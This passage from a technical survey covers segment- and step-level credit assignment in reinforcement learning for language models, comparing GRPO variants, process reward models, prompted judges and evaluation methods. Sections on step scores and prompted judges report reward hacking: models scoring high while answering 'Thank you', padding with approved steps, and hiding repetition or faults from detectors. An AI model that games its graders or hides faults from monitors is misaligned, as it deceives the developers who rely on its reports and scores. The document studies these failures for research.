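If the prover were the model itself, the second term would add nothing new on average, because the policy gradient already favours steps according to their advantages. A different prover changes the average direction of the updates, whereas the segment credit in earlier sections, if computed from exact values, only reduces their noise.

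This helps most when the model nearly always fails, because its values are then close to zero both before and after a helpful step. One way to build a better prover is to let the same model try $K$ times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a perfect checker picks the answer, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose $p$ is 0.05 before a step, 0.10 after a helpful step and 0.02 after a harmful one.

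| Attempts by the prover | Success before | Credit for the helpful step | Credit for the harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.19 | +0.16 | −0.11 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the difference between the steps is more than three times as large. With 300, the prover succeeds whatever the step was, so its success rate doesn't distinguish them. A good prover has to produce different results after the model's good and bad steps, and its advantages must still broadly agree with the model's own. Setlur and colleagues found that even a weaker model can meet these conditions and improve a stronger one.

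"Rewarding Progress" trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with these verifiers was five to six times as sample-efficient and over 6% more accurate than with a trained outcome reward model. The paper reports a gain of only 1% to 2% from earlier automated process reward models. But the prover has to generate the continuations that the verifiers learn from, so the method probably saves less in total compute than in training samples.

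The prover's term also trains the model to favor steps that help the prover. Setlur and colleagues keep the outcome term because training on the prover's advantages alone would mostly teach the model to perform about as well as the prover.

### How models exploit step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an influential reasoning model trained with GRPO, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

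- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people do not scale.
- A trained grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the grader takes more compute and complicates the training process.

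The discussion contains no measurements and does not rule out that the approach may still work. Process reward models helped rank finished answers and guide a search, but in large-scale training their benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

Estimating a segment's credit from sampled continuations largely avoids these problems, since segments need not be coherent, nobody has to judge them, and the reward still comes from checking the answer. Estimating credit with a critic is more vulnerable to them. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that an attempt at tree search was unsuccessful, partly because a fine-grained value model was difficult to train.

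In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the reward hacking mainly to the usual practice of crediting each step with its own score plus all later ones, as described earlier for *DeepSeekMath*. Suppose a model begins the baker's problem with two lines about its plan and then makes the same subtraction error as before. The scores below are invented, and the credit is shown before the program subtracts a baseline.

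| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First find the number of rolls" | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.8 |
| "Then subtract those sold" | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 72 − 50 = 32 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 32 ÷ 2 = 16 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Answer: 16 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the planning lines even though the solution fails. Adding more planning lines would raise the total, while any calculation could receive a low score. In the experiments, models trained this way learned to write about solving the problem without solving it.

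The alternative, called PURE, scores a solution by its worst step, as in the last column. Steps up to and including the worst one get its score, and later steps get zero. In practice, the program multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

It then sums the results as before. At $T = 0.1$, the setting used in the experiments, the subtraction error gets 99% of the weight, so ten more planning lines would barely change the total.

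This rule makes credit less precise because the correct line "6 × 12 = 72" gets the same −0.8 as the error, much as it would under GRPO. Summing changes in value would remove the reward for padding without making credit less precise, but a grader trained on human verdicts does not predict value.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. For the last column, the program also checked final answers for a tenth of the problems.

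| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as checking every answer, and on one benchmark it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 accuracy had fallen to around 30%, below that of the untrained model.

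The combined method scored 53.3, but most of its lead over the other two comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, of which it solved 33 and they solved 24 each. Without that set, the combined method averages 46.0 and the others 45.4 and 45.3. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B does not depend on AMC 2023. All scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours methods that peak and then decline.

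When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on step scores alone, the scores rose at update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. They saw such reward hacking in every run that used only step scores. The grader reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening without knowing that no solution will follow. Scoring by the worst step also favours these replies, since they contain no bad step.

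A change to the baseline produced another exploit. Comparing solutions by their average score per step penalized those with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

Checking some of the answers prevented these problems in the main runs. But in a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive outputs that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates.

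### Prompted judges

A judge that is only prompted needs no step labels or training of its own. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, show each solution to a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters and ask it to list the wrong steps. They usually collect four such critiques and flag a step if all four list it, or if at least half do. The reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = W_{\text{whole}}\, r - W_{\text{process}}\, e_t$$

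where $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $e_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a flagged step. With weights of 2 and 1, a token in a correct solution gets 2, or 1 if it belongs to a flagged step. In a failed solution it gets 0 or −1. The program then normalizes these rewards over all tokens in the group.

In the group of eight outputs for the baker's problem, six are correct. If each failed output has one wrong line out of four, and all lines are equally long, then after normalization, lines in correct outputs get +0.56, the wrong lines get −2.44, and the sound lines in failed outputs get −1.44. GRPO would give every line in a failed output −1.73. The judge increases the penalty for the error, but the sound line "6 × 12 = 72" still gets most of the penalty it would get without a judge.

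When all four critiques had to agree, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 0.4 to 2.5 points higher than with GRPO for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The larger gains reported for some models come from choosing the better voting rule for each model. GRPO was also a weak baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.3% before reinforcement learning and 31.2% after training with GRPO.

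The judge was at least ten times as large as the models being trained, so it could pass on knowledge they lacked. Using a prompted judge only to grade final answers gave roughly the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO. This suggests that the verdicts on individual steps mattered, but it does not show whether they helped by improving credit assignment or by adding information about mathematics.

Xie and colleagues also found that a model can exploit a judge's verdicts. When the penalty for flagged steps was too high, outputs filled with long, simple, correct steps while accuracy fell. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $W_{\text{whole}} = 2$, average accuracy was 28.8% with a penalty of 0.1, 29.4% with 1, 28.5% with 2 and 27.4% with 5.

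A judge's mistakes matter more here than in PROVER, where the judge only chooses which turns to measure. In CAPO, a sound step is directly penalized if the judge wrongly marks it as an error. Zhang treats judges, critics and process reward models as proxies for credit until someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions. Of the 42 methods he examined in detail, 32 address settings where a program can't readily verify intermediate steps.

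### Segments that a program can check

Some outputs consist of parts that each have their own reference answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, use this for models that describe images. For segment $s$ of output $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1,s}, \dots, r_{G,s})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,s}, \dots, r_{G,s})}$$

where $r_{i,s}$ measures how well the segment matches its reference. Suppose a model answers four questions about a set of charts and gets only the last one wrong. GRPO would combine the four results into one score for all tokens. SD-GRPO compares the fourth answer with the other outputs' fourth answers, so the error does not affect the credit for the first three. It needs no judge, critic or extra continuations.

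The gain over GRPO was clearest when the segments were long. On the chart questions, when the models wrote a short passage of reasoning before each answer, accuracy was 1.0, 2.3 and 2.2 points higher than with GRPO for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the differences were −0.4, +0.8 and −1.5 points. Kim and colleagues explain that a longer segment accumulates more noise from the scores of the other segments. The results are averages over three runs, but the test had only 272 questions, so one point is about three questions.

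When the model described several unrelated images in one output, SD-GRPO again scored higher than GRPO, and the gain was largest with seven images. The reward was similarity to a reference description, a looser test than checking an answer.

SD-GRPO rewards each segment only for its own quality and ignores its effect on later segments. This suits unrelated images, but not the captions of a scientific figure whose panels share a context. In the test on those captions, an equal mix of segment credit and whole-output credit worked best. The lines of the baker's solution depend on one another even more. Checking each line with a calculator could catch the error in "72 − 50 = 32", but not in "72 + 50 = 122", which is correct arithmetic but the wrong step for this problem.

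### Can outcomes replace step labels?

If outcome rewards contain nearly as much information as step labels, the labels may not be worth collecting. Jia and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a fixed dataset in which each output has only a total reward. Their procedure fits a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each output add up as closely as possible to its known total. A training algorithm then uses these fitted rewards as if they were real step rewards.

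Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected reward according to the fitted function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. The coverage term $C$ compares $\pi$ with the policy that produced the data. It is the largest ratio between how often the two reach a given state and take a given action there.

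The result is surprising because a fitted reward function could overrate one step, underrate the next by the same amount, and still give the right total. Such errors can show up when different paths pass through the same state. Suppose openings A and B both lead to a state where ending C begins. The totals for A–C and B–C then differ only because of the openings, so an error that cancels out on one path can change the total on the other.

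This argument fails for text generation, because the state is the whole text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same state, even if both establish that 22 rolls are left. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, their coverage term becomes essentially a ratio of the probabilities two policies give a whole output, which can grow exponentially with length. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to write each step of a solution, the ratio is 17 after 30 steps and about 14,000 after 100.

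The theorem concerns how much data is sufficient, not how much computation training takes. It also does not cover a model that keeps generating new data as it learns. Because of the $H^{3/2}$ term, tripling the number of steps multiplies the sufficient amount of data by 27 if nothing else changes.

The theorem also compares the total reward with the per-step rewards that add up to it. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, every step except the last has a reward of zero, so listing the rewards by step adds no information. A human judgment that a step is invalid is separate information and may contradict the outcome.

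### Right answers by bad methods

That extra information matters when a developer cares how the model reached its answer. Suppose a problem asks for the exact sum of an infinite series. The model adds up many terms, notices that the total is close to $\pi^2/6$, and submits that answer without deriving it. If the guess raises the value from 0.20 to 0.95, it gets a segment advantage of +0.75, probably the largest in the output. GRPO would also reward the guess, but segment credit concentrates the reward on it.

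*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess and verify because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived it or found it by searching. It recommends penalizing the process as well as the outcome, but leaves a controlled training experiment to future work.

A step grader can mark the guess as invalid, but this only helps if the grade carries enough weight in the reward. With CAPO's preferred weights, a flagged step in a correct solution still gets a reward of 1 before normalization, while a sound step in a failed solution gets 0. The setting that reversed this order, with a penalty of 5, had the lowest accuracy.

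Training a model on judgements of its reasoning text can also make that text a less reliable record of how the model works, because the model may learn to hide a fault from the judge instead of correcting it. Cheng and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they withheld the reward from outputs that a program flagged as repetitive. The model learned to repeat itself in ways the program could not detect.

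## Testing the credit and comparing it with an outcome-only reward

A method that divides credit among segments may assign the wrong credit, or it may assign the right credit and still train the model no better than a single score for the whole output would. Either problem could explain a poor benchmark result, so it makes sense to test the credit first. This test requires only a frozen copy of the model and enough continuations, without a training run.

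### Remeasuring a few boundaries

The developer picks perhaps 100 segments at random, before looking at the credit the method gave them. Picking the segments with the most extreme credits would make the method look worse than it is, because extreme estimates are partly luck. The model generates several hundred new continuations from the boundary before each segment and from the one after it, with the same settings as in training. The difference between the two success rates is the reference against which the segment's credit is compared.

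Near a value of 0.5, the standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{0.5/N}$ for $N$ continuations per boundary. To tell a true difference of 0.1 from zero at two standard deviations, we need

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{N}} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \quad N = 200$$

| True difference | Continuations per boundary, value near 0.5 | Value near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 72 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 288 |

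These numbers are a minimum. If the true difference is exactly 0.1, an estimate from 200 continuations exceeds two standard deviations only half the time. With 400 continuations, it does about 80% of the time.

This is practical for short solutions. Sampling 200 continuations on each side of 100 segments requires 40,000 in total, or about 10 million tokens if each averages 250. Kazemnejad and colleagues report generating up to 5,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, the sampling would take about half an hour, but with outputs of 20,000 tokens it would take most of a day.

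A developer who only wants the method's average error can sample fewer continuations per boundary and test more segments. The mean squared difference between the method's credit and the reference equals the method's mean squared error plus the variance of the reference, which the developer can estimate and subtract. This works only if the reference uses continuations that the method's estimate did not use.

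Low average error doesn't show that a critic can rank next steps. The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested explained most of the variance in its targets but ranked next steps hardly better than chance, so the test should also include several alternative next steps from the same state. Good calibration doesn't show this either. *OPPO* (2026), which introduces a method for token-level credit, checks its value estimates at four points along 500 solutions and finds that they get more accurate toward the end. But a forecast that repeated the problem's average success rate at every point would also be well calibrated, and it would give every segment zero credit.

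*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* uses a counterfactual test to find the tokens that affect the answer, then measures how many of them a credit signal ranks near the top. This checks where the credit falls. A signal could score well and still have the wrong sign on every token, so the check complements the comparison of values.

### The noise floor

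Even the reference is not perfectly repeatable. To sample a continuation, a program usually feeds the earlier text back to the model as a new prompt. Because computers round when they add numbers, the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with how many requests the GPU is handling and whether the model is reading a block of text or writing one token at a time. The token probabilities therefore differ slightly from the original ones. This occasionally changes which token the program draws, and the rest of the continuation then differs too.

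*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K problems. At tokens where the model's top two candidates were close, the experiment compared success rates after the chosen token and after the alternative. The main runs used four continuations for each candidate. The comparison was made in three passes with the same random seeds. The first resumed from the model's stored internal state, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third fed the text back in. The noise floor is the disagreement between the first two passes, since nothing was deliberately changed between them.

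| Compared with the first pass | Sign of the credit differs | Positive and negative swap | Overlap of selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 15.1% | 1.1% | 0.84 |
| Text fed back in | 33.8% | 3.9% | 0.68 |

The percentages leave out tokens where every pass gave zero credit. Most disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative number. The last column covers tokens that received a credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in at least one pass, and shows the share that reached that size in both.

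On average, feeding the text back shifted the credit by only −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Methods that average over many tokens are therefore fairly safe from the noise, but it can mislead methods that pick out individual "critical" tokens. In a test on ten problems, batch-invariant kernels (GPU routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch) eliminated the noise.

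The effect is probably less of a problem for training than it looks from the table. Because all passes shared their random seeds, the disagreement shows how often rounding turned a repeated draw into a new one. A method like VinePPO draws new random numbers for every continuation, so its estimates already vary by at least about this much. Rounding matters more where researchers assume that a replay is exact. When Matteson removed the sampling noise by always taking the most likely token in the continuations, re-fed text still gave a different sign in 40.2% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the exact repeat.

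The experiment covered one set of easy problems, one version of one inference program, and only tokens where the model had no clear top choice. It also did not compare two re-fed passes with each other. But the basic check is easy to copy and cheap, since all of Matteson's experiments together cost less than $10. A developer can run the whole reference measurement twice. If a method agrees with the reference as closely as the two runs agree with each other, the reference cannot be used to find further errors in the method.

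### When the log cannot settle the sign

Agents raise a harder problem, because a log of text, actions and outcomes may not contain enough information to determine the correct credit. Zhang proves this with a small example, which we restate here using a server. An agent can clear the server's cache or leave it alone. A warning light, which the log does not record, is on in half of the runs. The agent clears the cache exactly when the light is on, and every run succeeds.

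Two quite different environments would produce this log. The table gives the outcome of each action, with 1 for success. Only the outcomes in the first and last columns ever occur.

| | Light on, clear | Light on, leave | Light off, clear | Light off, leave | Average effect of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| World B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

In world A, clearing the cache rescues runs that would otherwise fail, while in world B it never helps and would break the server when the light is off. No calculation on the log can determine which world the agent is in, however many runs the log contains. The proof requires the agent to have seen something that is not in the log, so it does not apply to a model solving a mathematics problem without tools, whose choices depend only on the recorded text and on chance.

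Zhang also shows how a program can solve this problem. If it restores the same complete state, runs both actions from it, and treats the two branches identically afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect. For the server, the program must restore the light as well as the text.

The result must also state which alternative the text was compared with. A segment advantage compares a segment with what the model would have written on average, whereas Matteson compared a token with one particular replacement. In the baker's problem, the wrong "32" has a credit of −0.70 against the model's average. If the value after the correct "22" is 0.90, its credit against "22" is −0.80. Both numbers are right, but a test that mixes the two definitions would show an error where there is none.

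Zhang turns these conditions into a checklist for anyone who claims to have measured credit. It asks for:

- the unit that gets the credit and the alternative it is compared with
- the parts of the state that the experiment restored, matched or left hidden
- whether the comparison comes from a real rerun, a log or a model's prediction
- the policy, time limit and reward used after the action
- the uncertainty, and the result that would refute the claim
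- how the credit enters the training update

Zhang acknowledges that no independent researchers have yet tried the checklist before a study. It seems most useful for research on agents, where "credit" can easily mean different things in two papers.

### Giving the baseline everything except the credit

Once the credit has passed these tests, the next step is to compare the new method with a baseline in training. Ideally, both use the same model, data, compute, tuning and token filter, and differ only in how they assign credit.

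Extra sampling is the most obvious rival explanation, because many segment methods generate far more text than GRPO. GRPO could have used the same budget for larger groups, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* includes this control in its test of PROVER, which measures a single segment chosen by a judge. The table gives the average success rate on three agent tasks, in percent.

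| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra outputs | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO, tree version | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO, chain version | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Judge's scores used directly | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

The extra outputs did not improve GRPO's results, so they can't explain PROVER's lead. Assigning credit by segment did not help by itself, since both versions of SPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and about the same with the larger one. This comparison is weaker evidence against SPO than it looks, because its designers developed it for mathematics and other researchers adapted it to these tasks.

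Another possible explanation for PROVER's gain is that its judge, a separate model, may know things the trained model does not. The row for the judge's scores tests this by using the same judge to grade actions directly. This gave about half of PROVER's gain with the larger model and almost none with the smaller one. In a further control, the program picked segments at random but measured and credited them in the same way. The larger model then averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. Correctly measured credit apparently helped little when it went to arbitrary segments.

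All these figures come from one training run per method. The published spreads come from repeated evaluations of the trained model, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

Methods that generate the same number of tokens can still differ in training time. On ALFWorld, the tree version of SPO generated 35% fewer tokens per update than GRPO but took more than twice as long, because the program had to restore environments and wait at each branching point. On search questions, PROVER generated 17% more tokens than GRPO and took 62% longer. Every method trained for 100 updates, so the experiment does not show whether GRPO would have caught up if trained for the same number of hours.

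*OPPO* shows how far larger groups can go in mathematics. The scores are percentages for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Outputs per problem | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.8 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Token-level credit | 74.5 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.5 |

Token-level credit keeps a lead of 3.5 to 3.9 points over GRPO, and with four outputs it does slightly better than GRPO with 32. If this holds elsewhere, larger groups and finer credit don't substitute for each other, at least at these sizes.

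Token filters may also explain an improvement. When Guo and colleagues applied SPO's filter to GRPO, it closed most of the gap between the two methods. Any baseline should therefore use the same filter. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* adds a similar control, in which GRPO multiplies each token's credit by a random number between 0 and 1. If random weights help as much as calculated ones, the improvement does not come from the calculation.

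When a method uses extra information, its baseline should get the same information. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to write software tests, using scores for each step from a process reward model. Its controls combine the same scores into one number for the whole output, using the last score, the mean, the product or the minimum. Keeping the scores separate gave the best results, so the placement of the scores mattered as well as the information in them. With separate scores, 27.7% of tests both exposed a bug and had the correct expected output, compared with 25.2% for GRPO.

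*d-TreeRPO* (2025) applies the same logic to trees. It trains diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Every run used 16 completions per problem. Credit calculated from the tree beat a uniform outcome reward, both when the outcome-reward completions came from the same kind of tree and when they were sampled independently. The gap was largest on puzzles.

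Assigning credit to smaller units does not always improve results. *ProCredit* (2026) gives an agent credit for measured progress on a task and compares assigning that credit to whole turns with assigning it to single tokens. The token version spreads each turn's reward evenly across its tokens, so it adds no information. Task completion was higher with turn-level credit than with token-level credit, by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one.

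*Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a clear null result outside language models. It compares attributed with uniform credit in a small trading system, giving both the same information. Over 120 training runs, attributed credit did not meet the criterion for an improvement, and it did worse under stable market conditions. The runs took 84 seconds in total, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it shows that an attribution scheme can change where the updates go without improving the outcome.

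### Seeds, tuning and length

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that the result of a single run can be misleading. It uses GSM8K, with eight outputs per problem, to compare a variant of GRPO with a simpler rule called Sign. These are the accuracies, in percent, for three random seeds.

| Seed | GRPO variant | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 82.2 | 93.6 |
| 43 | 81.9 | 84.1 |
| 44 | 80.9 | 84.6 |

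Running only seed 42 would have shown a gain of more than 11 points, while the other two seeds suggest 2 to 4. On the harder MATH500 problems, the order reversed, with Sign scoring 29.3% and the GRPO variant 32.3%. Neither method uses segments, but chance can affect comparisons of segment credit in the same way.

Tuning can bias a comparison towards either method. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings and then used the same ones for VinePPO, which if anything favours PPO, the baseline. Sharing a learning rate can also favour one method, because segment credit and uniform credit produce updates of different sizes. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs and to choose the settings on problems that are not in the final test.

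The test also needs a generous output limit, because a method's lead under a short limit may come mostly from its outputs finishing sooner, as SPO's did. If a method uses restarts, the restarted outputs should be counted when setting GRPO's total, as Samanta and colleagues did in their experiments.

### What published comparisons report

Few papers meet all these conditions. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 56 of them propose a new way to assign credit. Zhang went through the full text of 42 of those 56 and recorded what each one reports.

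| What the paper reports | Number of papers, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a matched method that scores whole outputs | 40 |
| An experiment that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
| A figure for the extra computation | 21 |
| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 |
| No uncertainty of any kind | 21 |

Another 21 papers matched the model, data and budget only in part. Repeated training was rarest in work on reasoning, where one of the 15 papers reported it. Nine of the other 27 papers repeated training, even though agent training costs more per run. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and a missing figure does not mean that a method fails. But half the papers give no estimate of uncertainty, so a lead of one or two points in any one of them is hard to interpret.

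Zhang's recommendations are milder than one might expect after this audit. Zhang requires a baseline with the same compute or an explicit comparison of compute, but only recommends repeated training and an experiment that isolates the credit method.

The survey is less reliable on how individual methods work, so the original papers are a safer source for those details. It describes VinePPO's credit as the final reward minus the value before each token, but Kazemnejad and colleagues credit each step with the change in value from its start to its end. It also describes SPO as cutting between meaningful sub-problems, but Guo and colleagues place cuts by counting uncertain tokens and do not require segments to be meaningful.

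### The case for a single score

The burden of proof is on segment credit because an outcome-only reward is a strong alternative. Giving every step the same credit, based on an accurate check of the final answer, is unbiased apart from small distortions such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so more data reduces its errors. Credit from a critic, a judge or a reference solution can have systematic errors that more data doesn't correct.

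A single score also uses compute efficiently. GRPO uses every output it samples as both a measurement and a training example, while VinePPO uses most of its sampling on continuations that it never trains on. GRPO needs no second network, step boundaries or restored environments, each of which can introduce bugs.

An outcome-only reward also gives the model no intermediate scores to exploit. The model can still cheat the answer check, but it gains nothing by padding its solution with steps a grader would approve, as models did in the experiments with step graders.

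Developers have trained very capable models with uniform credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason only from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and the much larger Qwen 3.8 was also trained without a critic. Uniform credit is therefore good enough at scale, but it may not be the best option. The developers of GLM-5.2 chose a critic instead.

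The results on group size count somewhat against this case. In the PROVER experiment a larger group brought no gain, and in *OPPO* the gains shrank with each doubling. GRPO therefore can't always turn extra compute into accuracy, and finer credit may still help. Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more outputs or for finer credit. He conjectures that more outputs work better on short reasoning problems and finer credit on long agent tasks, which seems plausible, since uniform credit gets noisier as the number of decisions grows.

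### Does GRPO already give credit to steps?

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that whenever outputs in a group begin with the same text, GRPO is equivalent to an algorithm that scores steps. This is another argument for the simple method.

The proof rests on a short calculation. Let $\lambda$ be a set of outputs that share a beginning, and $|\lambda|$ the number of them. Each output pushes the shared tokens by its own advantage, and the pushes add up to

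$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} \hat A_i = |\lambda| \cdot \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{i \in \lambda}(R_i) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

This is the same update that would result from scoring the shared beginning by the average reward of the outputs that continue from it. Suppose three of the eight solutions to the baker's problem share an opening, and two of those three are correct. Their pushes are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, which add up to −0.58. Scoring the opening by its success rate of 0.67 gives each of the three outputs a push of −0.19, for the same total.

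The equivalence is exact if every token in the group carries equal weight, however long its output is, and the program updates only once on each batch, so that clipping has no effect.

Sullivan and Koller measured how often outputs overlap in practice by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six outputs. At least two outputs shared a beginning in all but 12 of 6,700 groups (99.8%), and the shared parts grew as the model converged. But a single common opening token counts as a shared beginning, so this percentage is only weak evidence of how much text gets this kind of credit.

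*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* correctly states that GRPO gives no credit within an output, which is consistent with the theorem. GRPO spreads each output's advantage evenly across its tokens, and differences between steps appear only when the updates from several outputs are added together. For example, the line "6 × 12 = 72" was unaffected when all eight solutions opened with it, because their updates cancelled. After an output diverges from all the others, every remaining token gets that output's full advantage, including any tokens before a late mistake. As in *TreeAdv*, a good step after a bad one can still get negative total credit, because credit is measured relative to the prompt.

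In agent runs, ordinary groups contain a good deal of step-level information, but many steps get none of it. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares steps only if their full contexts match exactly. This gave zero credit to 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld, either because no other run shared the context or because all the runs that did had the same outcome.

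Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden scores. Because the total grows with $|\lambda|$, a popular opening with poor average results gets a strong penalty, even if one of its continuations was the best in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of outputs that share it. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 48.4% with GRPO and 55.8% with λ-GRPO in one setting, and 53.9% and 57.4% in another. However, GRPO's score in the first setting was below the model's 51.8% before training, and each figure comes from one training run. The division also biases the gradient, which GRPO keeps unbiased by giving more weight to openings that the model writes more often.

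### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Most segments get almost no credit | The cuts enclose text the model was sure of, or the model always or never solves the problems | Leave out those problems, then remeasure a random sample of segments |
| Neighbouring segments often get large credits of opposite sign | A bad estimate at the boundary between them | Sample 200 or more new continuations from that boundary |
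| Repeating the same measurement changes the sign | Too few continuations, or rounding differences | Increase the number of continuations and use batch-invariant kernels |
| The critic predicts rewards well, but training does not improve | The critic has learned which problems are hard | Have it rank several next steps from one state |
| An agent's action looks helpful in the log but not in reruns | Hidden state influenced the agent's choice | Restore the full environment and run both actions |
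| The credit is accurate, but the gain over GRPO is small | Few segments affect the outcome, or the learning rate suits only one method | Count the segments with clear credit and tune both methods equally |
| The gain disappears when GRPO uses the same token filter | The filter caused it | Test all four combinations of filter and credit |
| The gain disappears when GRPO gets a larger group | Extra sampling caused it | Match both tokens and hours |
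| Random credit works as well as measured credit | Any uneven weighting helps, or the runs are too noisy to compare | Repeat both with several seeds |
| The gain shrinks at a long output limit | The model learned to finish sooner | Report accuracy and length at several limits |
| Step scores rise while correct answers fall | The model is exploiting the scores | Read a sample of outputs and check final answers |
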